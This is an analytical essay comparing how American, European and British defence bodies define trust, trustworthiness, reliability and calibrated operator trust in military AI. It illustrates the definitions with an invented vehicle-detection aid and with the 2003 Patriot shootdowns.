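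The slash in "deserving/receiving" largely removes the distinction between trustworthiness and trust. If everybody in a unit admires an aid that misses 65 vehicles in 100, the aid receives a great deal of trust but deserves very little. JFAC's scheme has only one measure for both, so it cannot record the difference. The scheme also fits people better than software. Two companies can each decide how far to trust the other, but the vehicle aid has no trustwillingness towards the analyst to calibrate.

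JFAC's treatment of assurance is better. It defines assurance as confidence in something, and treats it as a means of evaluating trustworthiness and informing trustwillingness. This gives the person deciding whether to trust the system evidence on which to base that decision. JFAC accepts arguments and evidence both for and against a claim, so a test in which the aid failed belongs in the file.

The department's Responsible AI office has also used trust as a goal. In *Operationalizing AI Assurance*, a set of slides from when he headed that office, Johnson says responsible AI ensures that systems do what they are supposed to do, that they don't do what they are not supposed to do, and that "Warfighters trust them". The first two closely match Tate's first two conditions for trustworthiness, but Tate's third is that the intended users dependably employ the system correctly.

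The difference matters for the vehicle aid because a unit that accepts every box in a dust storm passes Johnson's third test but fails Tate's. Johnson wants trust because it "catalyzes adoption", which is true enough, but adoption is useful only where the aid works. His slides also list a mapping between the office's toolkit and NIST's AI framework. A contractor can use such a mapping to see which terms correspond, but both vocabularies remain in use.

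### The five principles and the case for military terms

The US Department of Defense had its own terms for AI before NIST published a framework. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, which require AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The deputy secretary of defense reaffirmed them in May 2021. In 2022, CSET published a proposal by Emelia Probasco that the department keep only "responsible" and "traceable" and replace the rest with terms from NIST's draft AI framework.

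| Defence principle | What it requires | Nearest NIST terms | CSET's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Responsible** | Personnel use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for AI | Accountability | Keep |
| **Equitable** | The department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias | Fairness, managing bias | Adapt to "managing bias" |
| **Traceable** | The relevant people understand the technology and how others built and use it, with auditable methods, data sources and documentation | Transparency, with parts of accountability and interpretability | Keep |
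| **Reliable** | AI has well-defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life | Reliability, with safety, security and accuracy as separate terms | Adapt to "reliability" |
| **Governable** | AI does its intended job, and people can notice unintended consequences and switch it off | Safety, accuracy | Adapt to "safe" |

CSET also recommended adopting six NIST terms that the principles left implicit or omitted: accuracy, robustness, transparency, explainability, interpretability and privacy. It left out security and resilience because the department had long-standing processes for both.

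The argument is strongest for "reliable". The defence principle puts safety, security and effectiveness under that one word, though engineers must test each differently. It also has no term for consistency over time. CSET imagines a program that recognises 99.99% of mobile missile launchers when new but only 98% later, when it mistakes the rest for civilian vehicles such as buses. Errors per 10,000 sightings of launchers would rise from one to 200. NIST's definition of reliability covers this change because it specifies a period of time.

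"Managing bias" is also an improvement, though a smaller one. A system can be rightly biased towards the woodland camouflage of one region. If it then moved to a region with different patterns, its users would have to notice and adjust, whereas "minimise" might suggest that the developer had already dealt with bias before delivery.

Replacing "governable" with "safe" would weaken the requirement that people be able to shut a system down. CSET points out that NIST's draft lists this ability among common approaches to safety, but there it is a means of preventing harm, whereas the defence principle requires it outright. A small supply drone that ignored every order to return but never hurt anyone might be safe without being governable. Testers can also work with the existing term, because the department's guidebook tells them to look for undesired behaviour and to assess how people would disengage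 a system that showed it.

CSET's reasons for keeping "responsible" and "traceable" are more convincing. Both principles place duties on people. A commander is responsible for sending an autonomous vehicle where its presence escalates a conflict, even if the vehicle takes no aggressive action. Traceability requires that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding" of the technology, so a unit with untrained analysts would fall short even if another unit used the same aid properly. NIST can advise developers and inform the public but cannot require training, whereas the department has authority over the people who develop and use its systems. CSET adds that the department still had to decide who counts as relevant personnel and how they would qualify.

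Adopting all of NIST's terms would therefore have changed two instructions to people into descriptions of equipment. Keeping separate terms, however, means that contractors who sell to both civilian and military customers must learn two vocabularies. CSET hoped that common terms would reduce this burden and help American officials negotiate international norms.

By February 2025, little of the advice had reached the testers' guidebook. It summarises the department's policies as requiring AI that is safe, secure, effective, governable, accountable, traceable and reliable. That list still includes "governable" and omits accuracy, explainability and privacy. The guidebook's glossary does define robustness, which CSET had said was missing from defence guidance, but the definition differs from NIST's.

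### What changed in 2026

On 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy with a passage that claims to clarify "Responsible AI". It mentions neither NIST nor the five principles. It rules out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers, and models whose suppliers restrict lawful military uses. The strategy gave CDAO 90 days to set benchmarks for model objectivity as a primary criterion for buying models, and gave acquisition officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services.

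Objectivity is a quality of a system, and testers could measure it, at least for a chatbot. What it would add to accuracy for the vehicle aid is less clear. Permission for any lawful use is a term of the contract, and the aid finds the same number of vehicles in dust whether or not its licence forbids targeting. The term determines whose purposes the supplier will let the aid serve, which is closer to what the Future of Life Institute called loyalty than to anything on NIST's list.

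In the same strategy, the department lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to remove, and says that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A leader can reasonably accept a less trustworthy system when time is short, but that decision does not make the system more trustworthy.

The strategy's measures of success may matter more to testers than its remarks on responsibility. CDAO must develop metrics for how much people use AI systems and how the systems affect missions, and the department will fund or drop systems mainly based on these metrics. Usage measures reliance. If commanders require 3,000 analysts to use a poor aid while 200 choose a better one, the poor aid scores 15 times higher on usage. Data on mission impact could correct this, but it is much harder to collect than user logs, which are available daily.

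The strategy did not openly repeal the five principles, but it ordered CDAO to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. The "equitable" principle could therefore be disputed, because somebody might read the word as a reference to the diversity policies that the strategy rejects. The principle is about unintended bias, such as that of an aid trained only on desert images.

Congress had meanwhile asked for more testing in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025) ordered the department to create a team, under the head of CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, documentation and security requirements, and compliance with ethical principles. The section doesn't specify those principles or define trust or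 trustworthiness. It requires procedures for using other agencies' assessments of AI models, so the department might use NIST's work.

The law set a deadline of 1 June 2026 for creating the team and 1 June 2027 for completing the framework. The department must then assess all its "major" AI systems by 1 January 2028. To count as major, a system must be in operational use, have at least 500 users a year, and affect an information system that is high-impact or whose compromise would do serious harm. An aid used by 40 analysts would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, even if many air strikes depended on its output. The last criterion also shows the influence of cybersecurity, because it concerns harm from a compromised system, although a system can do as much harm when it works exactly as built.

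Courtney reports that another section of the act gave the department 180 days to write a policy on the cybersecurity and governance of AI, covering threats such as tampering with models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, a further section bars the department from using AI from companies such as DeepSeek, with waivers for some research and security work. This ban is based on who made a model, regardless of how it performs in tests.

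In Courtney's view, the strategy provides speed and the act provides safeguards, but neither sets out how the armed services can achieve both at once. The services also have no common standard of evidence for an assurance case.

### The position in December 2026

The five principles are still the department's stated basis for responsible AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an audit published in October 2026, describes Responsible AI as the approach that implements them "to advance the trustworthiness of AI systems". However, Oliverio reports GAO's finding that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April 2026. The council meant to coordinate the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had kept the responsible office from organising meetings. Eisner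 (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, reports that, according to officials, the department's AI projects do not always closely follow its guidelines.

Procurement has moved towards the administration's priorities. In October, Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon's head of contracting policy had sent acquisition leaders a memo to support presidential directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

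CDAO is now called the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported in November that the change of terminology does not alter existing rules on AI, and that the office has promised to continue its programmes without interruption. Its website now lists only two officials, so outsiders can no longer look up who else is responsible for what.

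| Text | Standing in December 2026 | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Five ethical principles (2020) | Still the basis of Responsible AI, according to GAO; guidance must also fit the January strategy | Duties for people and requirements for systems |
| NIST's security controls | Formally adopted for defence systems | Protection of information |
| NIST's AI framework (2023) | Voluntary, and under revision at NIST | Seven characteristics, and a method for managing risk that the testers' guidebook recommends |
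| Testers' guidebook (February 2025) | Guidance | Test methods, but no definition of trust or trustworthiness in its glossary |
| MITRE briefing (September 2025) | A proposal, with no directive cited for its claim of adoption | Two quoted definitions and a set of checklists |
| January 2026 strategy | An order from the secretary | Objectivity, lawful use, speed and usage metrics |
| Section 1533 | Law, with the framework due by June 2027 | Performance standards and tests that the team has yet to define |

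The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee's draft for the next defence act, proposes a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Incident reports would give testers a record of what went wrong in the field, which checklists and usage logs cannot provide. For now, the team that Congress ordered under section 1533 can use NIST's seven characteristics, the five principles or its own wording, and has until June to choose.

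## How European and British defence bodies define the same terms

Allied forces share equipment and operate together, so a British or Italian official may have to decide whether to accept an American test report on the vehicle-marking aid. To do so, the official needs to know what the testers meant by words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable". Two documents show how far definitions of these terms can differ within Europe. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is a non-binding white paper, while the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), also known as JSP 936, is a directive that British defence staff must follow.

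### The European white paper

The European Defence Agency (EDA) is an EU body that supports military cooperation between member states. Volunteers wrote its white paper, which they offered as "food for thought". They came from companies such as Airbus, Thales and Leonardo, from research institutes and from some defence ministries.

Their glossary has no entry for trust or trustworthiness. They come closest to a definition in the chapter on ethics, where they write that trustworthiness "refers to attributes such as reliability, accuracy, robustness, and transparency". They add that a trustworthy system can still be unethical, such as a highly reliable credit-scoring system that perpetuates bias. But the same chapter adopts the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI, which include "diversity, non-discrimination, and fairness", so the credit-scoring system would not be trustworthy under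 those requirements.

The working group summarises NIST's seven characteristics and recommends NIST's framework, along with several ISO standards, as a source of requirements. It then lists 45 properties of its own. This is a little odd, because the group complains in its ethics chapter that such lists are abstract and don't help developers to build anything. But its list is meant to be more practical than most. Before the critical design review, a late check on the design, the buyer's team identifies risks and links each one to properties that testers can measure. After the system is built, testers use the same measures to check whether the precautions worked, and officials decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

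An annex is meant to give a definition, a reference and a metric for each property, but at least eight, including autonomy and observability, have "None" for both reference and metric. For at least eight others, the annex refers to ISO/IEC 22989. That vocabulary also defines trustworthiness, but the working group didn't put the definition in its glossary.

### Reliability, explainability and the off switch

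The European Defence Agency's annex defines reliability as consistent intended behaviour, with correct outputs throughout operation. Its metric has five parts, which come from a CSET article with the discouraging title *Why Improving AI Reliability Metrics May Not Lead to Reliability*. Suppose the vehicle aid learned from images of open ground in clear air. The results might look like this:

| What testers evaluate | Invented result for the aid |
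|---|---|
| Performance on data like the training data | Finds 95 of 100 vehicles in clear air |
| Performance on data with some variation | Finds 85 of 100 in light haze |
| Ability to recognise very different data | Gives no warning that dusty images are unfamiliar |
| Whether its stated confidence matches its results | Gives 100 boxes in dust a confidence of 90%, but only 35 contain vehicles |
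| Resistance to inputs designed to fool it | Misses trucks under patterned netting |

These results don't involve the user, but they depend on how testers classify the dust. If testers treat it as a variation on the training data, they count the vehicles found, and 35 in 100 is a very poor score. If they treat it as a different kind of data, they check whether the aid notices the difference, and an aid that found the same 35 but flagged every dusty image would do well. The annex sets no pass mark for any of the five parts and no rule for combining them.

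The annex defines explainability as including the origin of the data and the ability to explain how the system arrived at an output. One stated purpose is to "generate more trustworthiness in the system itself from the user perspective". This is perceived trustworthiness, which is the user's judgement of the system rather than a property of the system. A good explanation might well reduce it, for example by showing that the aid's outputs in dust are little better than guesses.

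The metric is better than the definition. Testers choose a set of standard questions and measure how relevant the system's information is to answering them. For the aid, the questions might be why it marked this patch, what would have made it leave the patch unmarked, and when its boxes are likely to be wrong. A display that highlights pixels helps with the first question but hardly at all with the third. Analysts' enjoyment of the display doesn't raise the score. Testers would still have to check that the information is true and that analysts understand it.

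The annex takes its wording on governability from NATO's Principles of Responsible Use, the alliance's baseline for military AI. People must be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The annex suggests seven example metrics, which cover the origin and quality of data, compliance with ethical guidelines, downtime, security incidents, response times and stakeholder satisfaction. None requires anyone to try switching the system off. The satisfaction metric also treats people's attitudes as evidence about a property of the system, so analysts who liked the aid could raise its governability score in a survey.

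### The drone operator

The working group states the distinction most clearly in its annex on human factors, where the European Defence Agency defines calibrated trust as user trust that corresponds to "the actual trustworthiness of the system". The annex illustrates the problem of calibrating trust with an invented case.

An operator is flying a small armed drone towards enemy armoured personnel carriers. Jamming may cut her signal, so the drone has an autonomous mode that can track and strike a target she has confirmed. It can't tell friend from foe, because both sides use similar equipment. She has used this technology in the field only twice, and the fast-moving carriers are throwing up large clouds of dust that might confuse the AI. After a colleague steering by hand loses the connection on the final approach, the operator confirms her target and switches to the autonomous mode. Her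 video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, but a second drone shows that the strike has immobilised the carrier.

The success is weak evidence of whether her trust was calibrated. Steering by hand had just failed for her colleague, so an operator with a low opinion of the autonomous mode might have made the same choice. It is also weak evidence of how well the mode performs in dust. Suppose she had thought it equally likely that the mode hits 40% or 90% of the time in dust. After one hit, the probability she gives the 90% rate should rise from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.4), or about 69%.

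According to the working group, an estimate of the drone's chance of tracking and hitting a target in that context would have helped her. She also needed training on what the drone does if it loses its target. Both would have helped her judge the drone's trustworthiness, which she could not judge from the result of a single strike.

### What the British mean by "dependable"

The Ministry of Defence mostly avoids the word "trustworthiness". Its concept of dependability is "how much the user can rely on" the safe, secure and correct operation of a system in a given context, which includes the task, the human involvement, the environment and the system's constraints. This is close to treating trustworthiness as a disposition to serve a specified use, setting and group of users. The word "can" matters because a user may rely on a system much more than the evidence justifies.

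The ministry requires confidence in the system to be in proportion to how much people rely on it, but gives no scale of dependability. Modest evidence might be enough if analysts use the aid's boxes only to decide where to look first, but the official who owns the risk needs much stronger evidence if analysts never look outside the boxes. This is sensible, but it makes the amount of evidence depend on a forecast of how people will behave. If analysts later stop searching by eye, evidence that was adequate may become inadequate, even though the aid hasn't changed.

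Little of this wording comes from the international texts. The directive cites nothing by NIST, and the only ISO standard in its reference list is about ergonomics. The directive relies on British defence standards for safety and on the ministry's own five ethical principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The EDA's annex also defines dependability, but as only one of 45 properties. There it means the "ability to perform as and when required", and testers measure it by counting failures and faults. Calling the aid dependable could therefore be a much smaller claim in a European report than in a British one.

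To show that a system is dependable, suppliers must demonstrate their competence and provide evidence that suits the intended use. Project teams must test the AI across its operational design domain, the range of conditions it was designed for, including the boundaries and realistic edge cases. Risk owners judge whether the evidence is adequate. Each major organisation in the ministry must have a Responsible AI Senior Officer, who makes sure that proper assurance is in place. All of them had appointed one by 2025, according to UK Defence Journal. The organisations' executive boards send a yearly statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's most senior civil servants.

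Where AI replaces an existing method, one permitted argument is that it is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to that method, but this argument needs care. Suppose nine in ten vehicles appear in clear air and one in ten in dust. An analyst working by eye finds 85% of those in clear air and 70% of those in dust, or 83.5% overall. The AI aid finds 95% and 35%, or 89% overall. If "globally" means "on average", the aid passes even though it finds only half as many vehicles in dust as the analyst. The edge-case tests should expose this, but a summary that gives only the overall figure would not show it.

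The ministry's requirement is fairly clear because it uses the word "dependable", but the ministry confuses trust with trustworthiness again when it explains its aims. It writes that its ethical principles are key to developing trust, then says that by trust it means "building reliable systems" under meaningful human control, which is closer to trustworthiness. In the chapter on training, "trust" has its ordinary meaning again, and users must learn to calibrate their trust to different conditions. In a passage about allies, the ministry welcomes processes that increase trust because they help to "eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and let decision-makers move faster. But hesitancy is sometimes appropriate, for example when an analyst has to judge the aid's boxes in a dust storm.

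These details are from version 1.1 of the directive (November 2024). In 2025 the Ministry of Defence called Part 1 its "principal policy framework" for adopting AI safely and responsibly. It had promised to review the directive at least every two years, so a review was due by November 2026. AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, a page for defence project teams, lists Part 2 and the ministry's toolkit for assessing ethical risk as unavailable to the public, so outsiders can read the duties in Part 1 but not all of the guidance on carrying them out. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that the ministry's Defence AI Centre has published a handbook for practitioners, which gives suppliers some indication of the evidence the ministry expects.

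### One finding under four sets of headings

Suppose that in tests the vehicle aid finds 95 of every 100 vehicles in clear air but only 35 in dust, yet the analysts who use it give it an average of 6 out of 7 on a trust questionnaire. Each body would classify the test results and the trust score differently.

| Wording | The aid fails in dust | Analysts like it |
|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI framework | "Valid and reliable", the base of the seven characteristics | Under none of the seven |
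| MITRE's briefing for American testers | Outside its definition of trustworthiness, which covers security and privacy | Trust |
| European Defence Agency | Reliability, and perhaps robustness or model correctness | Poorly calibrated trust, if they also like it in dust; a satisfaction survey could put it under governability |
| Ministry of Defence | Reliability, and therefore dependability | A matter for training, and no evidence of dependability |

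The British and European bodies use similar headings but define robustness differently, which can mislead an ally. The ministry defines it as handling inputs outside the intended design and responding appropriately, while the EDA's annex defines it as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". Suppose a British team defines the operational design domain as clear air and sets a reliability target of 90 vehicles in 100, which the aid meets. In dust, the aid only has to respond appropriately, for instance by blanking its boxes and telling the analyst to search by eye. It could then count as robust under the British definition, but not under the European one, because it doesn't maintain its performance in dust. An Italian unit that took "robust" in the British report in the European sense might expect the aid to find vehicles on a dusty road.

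It would be safer for allies to exchange test counts than just the headings used to report them. The Italian official needs to know how many vehicles were present in each condition, how many the aid found, how many false boxes it drew, which version the testers used and who operated it. The official can then apply an Italian threshold to the dust figure, whatever heading the British used. This approach is consistent with existing British rules. When the ministry uses foreign AI, the Responsible AI Senior Officer must be satisfied that it meets British policy, and project teams must analyse any differences between the test environment and the final operational system. In 2024 NATO's Data and AI Review Board was working on a certification standard for responsible AI. A shared certificate could avoid a lot of duplicated testing if it stated the operating conditions.

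Even a full set of counts can go out of date quickly. The EDA's working group expects armed forces to retrain some models overnight, for example after an enemy covers its missile batteries with vegetation.

The analysts' rating of 6 out of 7 is even harder to transfer, because it comes from one group with its own training and experience. If they worked mostly in clear air, their good opinion may be reasonable in those conditions. The Italian official can't count the rating in the aid's favour, but can take it as a warning that Italian analysts may also come to like the aid and keep relying on it in dust unless someone teaches them not to.

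## Matching an operator's trust to what the system can do

Calibrated trust rises and falls with the system's trustworthiness from one situation to the next. An analyst may trust the vehicle-marking aid the right amount in clear air but too much if she keeps relying on it in dust. When she over-trusts the aid, she accepts boxes she ought to check, and when she under-trusts it, she searches by eye where the aid would have done better. She can do both in one shift, so asking whether she trusts the aid too much overall is of little use.

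### Why the average is not enough

Suppose the analyst has to decide whether each patch of ground in an image contains a vehicle. The aid is right 90% of the time in clear air and 60% of the time in dust. When she works alone, she is right 75% of the time in both conditions, which are equally common.

| What the analyst does | Right in clear air | Right in dust | Right overall | Share of patches left to the aid |
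|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the aid's answer | 90% | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| Always ignores it | 75% | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Accepts it for a random half of the patches | 82.5% | 67.5% | 75% | 50% |
| Accepts it only in dust | 75% | 60% | 67.5% | 50% |
| Accepts it only in clear air | 90% | 75% | 82.5% | 50% |

The aid averages 75%. If the analyst believes it performs at 75% in every condition, her trust matches its average performance exactly but doesn't improve her results, because any policy that treats clear air and dust alike gives 75%. The extra 7.5 points come entirely from telling the two conditions apart. Lee and See call this "resolution", meaning how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. The last three rows would also look identical in a log that recorded only how often she used the aid.

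An average also goes out of date when the weather changes. If dust covers 80% of the images in summer, always accepting the aid gives 66%, while using it only in clear air gives 78%. An analyst who had matched her trust to the yearly average would now trust the aid too much, although neither she nor the aid had changed.

Even if her trust is perfectly calibrated, whether she should accept the aid's answer also depends on how accurate she is. Two colleagues could share her accurate beliefs about the aid and still be right to act differently from her. A veteran who is right 95% of the time should ignore the aid in both conditions, and a recruit who is right half the time should accept its answers in both, even though it is wrong on 40% of patches in dust.

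### The Pentagon's test of calibration

The Department of Defense guidebook for developmental testers, summarising CDAO's framework, treats an operator's trust as properly calibrated when their "reliance on the system matches the system's performance". It does not explain how a rate of use could match a rate of success. Read literally, the test would have the analyst accept the aid's answer for 90% of patches in clear air and 60% in dust. If she chose those patches at random and judged the rest herself, she would be right

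- in clear air, 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 75% = 88.5% of the time
- in dust, 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 75% = 66% of the time

which averages 77.25%. That is better than 75% but well short of the 82.5% she could get by accepting every answer in clear air and none in dust. A more useful reading is that she should rely on the aid wherever it does better than the alternative. To apply it, testers need her unaided score in each condition as well as the aid's.

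On either reading, the test measures behaviour, which helps when people don't know how much they trust a system or won't say. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) cites experiments in which people's ratings of their trust did not match their actions, and concludes that reliance is the better measure of calibrated trust. Behaviour also causes the missed trucks. An analyst can rate their trust in the aid 2 out of 7 for dusty images and still pass its boxes on when 400 images are waiting.

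The test misleads when something other than trust explains the behaviour. That overloaded analyst would fail it because of her workload. A tester who attributed the result to misplaced trust might send her on a course about the aid's limits, which she already knows, when she needs fewer images or more colleagues.

It can also pass people with badly calibrated trust. Suppose a unit has a standing order to switch the aid off in dust, and two analysts both obey it. One understands that dust blurs the outlines the aid depends on. The other thinks the aid is excellent everywhere and the order is overcautious. The unit then moves to snowy country, where the aid performs just as poorly but no order applies. The first analyst checks the aid's output and the second doesn't, though they behaved the same way in the desert.

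The guidebook's chapter on human-machine teams offers a partial remedy. According to the chapter, test outcomes alone are insufficient because tests cover too few conditions, so testers must also find out whether the decisions "were made for valid reasons". CDAO would have them check whether operators can predict what the system will do and know its limits, which would distinguish the two analysts. It also wants training assessed on representative troops, since engineers and "golden" crews may know about weaknesses that ordinary operators don't.

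According to the guidebook, the plan for how troops will use a system must help operators calibrate their trust wherever that trust affects the mission. Evaluators can often judge such a plan before anyone has chosen a design. For example, if the plan gives an analyst three seconds per image, she cannot check much of the system's output, however much she trusts it.

### What failed in the Patriot shootdowns

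The 2003 Patriot shootdowns are the standard military example of over-trust, though trust was only part of what went wrong. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes the first shootdown. On 22 March, two days into the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and recommended firing. The crew believed a missile was coming to destroy their post and fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the jet.

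So the operators saw a track that the computer had labelled as a missile. They had time to check it and could still have destroyed the interceptor in flight, but Razin and Alexander recount that the Army had trained them to trust the system. Even without that training, pausing while a missile seemed to be approaching would have taken some courage.

The Army had trusted Patriot too much before its crews did. In the 1991 Gulf War, the system failed to engage a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, and it reportedly had repeated close calls with friendly aircraft. An unpublished report predicted further trouble, but the Army and its main contractor praised the system's success. The Army knew the autonomous mode had problems with aircraft but considered it suitable for use against missiles under human supervision, which is safe only if the system can tell an aircraft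 from a missile.

Accounts differ on why it could not do so in March 2003. The National Interest's *Fact*, drawing on the analyst Lambeth, reports that the British ultimately blamed the Tornado's malfunctioning identification equipment, whereas an unofficial account blamed Patriot for misidentifying the aircraft. Both may be true, since an aircraft that sends no friendly signal is easier to misidentify. *Machine Failing* (2024) points to an earlier disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors during Patriot's development. It accepts that human error contributed but argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented the malfunction. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) blames a complex mix of human and machine failures.

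The wrong label was a failure of the system, or of the system together with the Tornado's equipment. Firing on the label was a failure of trust, and much of the responsibility for it belongs to the people who designed the training. Nobody can usefully divide the blame into percentages, because Razin and Alexander say that removing any one of the many factors would have prevented the deaths. But correcting the software and having crews question odd tracks are not interchangeable remedies. The correction removes errors that engineers know about. Questioning odd tracks offers some protection against errors not yet found, but it slows the response to real missiles.

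The crews needed to trust one particular message less. General distrust of Patriot would have been a poor remedy, given its success against ballistic missiles in that war. Suppose, with invented figures, that friendly aircraft fly 30,000 sorties within range and the system mistakes one in every 15,000 for an anti-radiation missile. It is right about friendly aircraft more than 99.99% of the time, yet it raises two false alarms. If the enemy fires two real anti-radiation missiles and the system recognises both, half its warnings about such missiles are wrong, but a crew that knew only the 99.99% figure would fire every time.

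Calibrated trust is most useful to people who can choose whether to rely on a system. Allied pilots had good reason to distrust Patriot but could do little about it. Lambeth reported that their stress rose notably whenever they flew within Patriot's range, and that some of those whose aircraft its radar locked onto dropped chaff, manoeuvred violently and called the radar control planes to have the lock broken.

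### The Center for Calibrated Trust

In August 2023, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on 'calibrated trust' in AI* reported that about $20 million would go to a new Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute would coordinate the center, and the Pentagon's research and engineering office would sponsor it. Kim Sablon, the office's official in charge of trusted AI, wanted testers and researchers to work together on standard methods for measuring and calibrating trust and for providing evidence for assurance. She planned to start with qualitative data from tabletop exercises and use them to shape simulations.

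The centre's remit covers both trust and trustworthiness. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* says that the centre aims to ensure systems are safe, reliable and trustworthy before they reach users in critical situations, and that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust. *CaTE Data Curation for Trustworthy AI* (Clemens-Sewall, Cervantes and colleagues, 2025) gives development teams practical guidance on promoting trustworthiness while they prepare data.

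CaTE published its guidebook on 11 April 2025. According to *Expanded Vocabulary Research* (2026), a set of online research notes, Mellinger, Brooks, Fairfax and Justice wrote it to help people develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, with an emphasis on "system trustworthiness and operator trust". According to the same notes, CaTE defines calibrated trust as a process in which people, through their interactions with a machine, work towards an ideal state where they place "an appropriate amount of trust in machine intelligence", given its strengths and weaknesses.

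The mention of strengths and weaknesses is useful because it discourages people from matching their trust to the system's average performance. Calling calibrated trust a process is less helpful to a tester. A unit could strive towards the ideal state for years while still passing on bad boxes, and under this wording its trust might count as calibrated the whole time. It would be clearer to call the process "calibration" and keep "calibrated trust" for the state.

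### The Army's study of soldiers

For CaTE, an Army laboratory at Picatinny Arsenal in New Jersey tried to measure soldiers' trust in armed robots. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems* (Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes six events with 114 soldiers, most of them infantry. The abstract on the conference's website gives the number as "over 80", probably because it mentions only four kinds of event, which had 80 participants in total.

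| Event | Soldiers | What they did | When they answered questions about trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop war game | 13 | Planned two attacks, first without robots, then with a few armed robots expected by 2030, then with more expected by 2040 | After each scenario |
| Drone demonstrations | 10 | Handled four kinds of drone, watched live fire and heard explanations of failures | After each demonstration |
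| Virtual environment | 26 | Used a simulated armed drone and a four-legged robot while researchers recorded performance and reliance | Afterwards |
| Force-on-force exercises | 18 | Fought mock battles by day and night over three weeks; 11 of them used an armed drone | Before and after training, then after platoon and company missions |
| Engineering integration event | 23 | Used a four-legged robot and AI planning tools in platoon exercises | Before and after training, then after the exercises |
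| Live fire | 24 | 18 dropped training rounds from drones; 6 worked with an armed four-legged robot | Before and after training, then after using the machines |

Researchers also lived alongside soldiers for a month, fitted them with body cameras and audio recorders, and used the terrain and the mistakes from earlier events to build the virtual environment. Few laboratory studies of trust come this close to field conditions. The breakdowns were informative too. The drone event ended when all three drones had broken. The armed robot malfunctioned, so only four of its six soldiers could zero the weapon and finish a round of practice.

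The laboratory wrote its own questionnaire because researchers had validated the existing ones mainly on civilians or on young service members with little operational experience. With advice from a major and a sergeant at West Point, it asked soldiers to choose between the AI and a "battle buddy" for jobs such as staying concealed, giving covering fire, avoiding friendly casualties and carrying out orders to kill without close supervision. Soldiers rated some statements from 1 to 5, marked others true or false, and explained their answers.

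Asking about a human alternative is useful because it comes closer to the choice a soldier faces than a general question about trust does. The drone analyst makes a similar comparison between the aid and her own eyes. Asking about separate jobs could also show that a soldier would let the robot watch a flank but not open fire.

However, the questionnaire did not work as intended. Mezzacappa and colleagues ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of questions whose answers vary together, on the responses from the virtual environment, the force-on-force exercises and the integration event. It produced four groups. One concerned whether the machine followed the plan and functioned, another its negligence or danger, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth consisted of positive questions about trust, which ran in the opposite direction from what the researchers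 expected. They concluded that this version "may not be a clear measure of trust", and partly blamed confusing questions that asked two things at once. The three events had only 67 soldiers in total, and several answers from the same soldier are not independent, so the grouping may be unstable.

The study reports no result on calibration. Its data were still being processed when the paper appeared, and the authors hoped further funding would allow a full analysis. The live-fire event is the most promising part of the study for testing calibration, because the researchers divided the 18 drone users into three groups whose drones succeeded to different degrees. If trust followed performance, the groups with the worse drones should have trusted them less. With about six soldiers in each group, only a large difference would be detectable. The virtual environment could provide a second check,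 because it recorded reliance and performance together.

### Over-trust under controlled conditions

It is rarely clear how much over-trust contributed to an accident. Razin and Alexander point out that Tesla was the company people trusted most in early 2022 to develop safe self-driving cars, yet its cars accounted for 91% of crashes related to self-driving. They attribute more than 700 crashes to probable over-trust. Tesla may well have had an interest in raising trust instead of calibrating it, as they argue, but its share of crashes depends on how many of its cars are on the road, and crash records don't show what the drivers believed.

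A controlled comparison can do better. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice in place of one's own checking, including when the advice is wrong. To measure it, testers could show analysts 100 dusty patches without the aid and a matched set with it, then score the patches where the aid is right separately from those where it is wrong. The results might look like this:

| Dusty patches | Analyst right alone | Analyst right with the aid |
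|---|---|---|
| 60 where the aid is right | 45 | 57 |
| 40 where the aid is wrong | 30 | 12 |
| All 100 | 75 | 69 |

In this invented case, the analyst avoids 12 errors by using the aid but makes 18 that she would not have made without it, so she does slightly worse overall. The separate rows explain this result, which the total alone would not, and they suggest that a way of flagging doubtful boxes would help more than further encouragement to use the aid.

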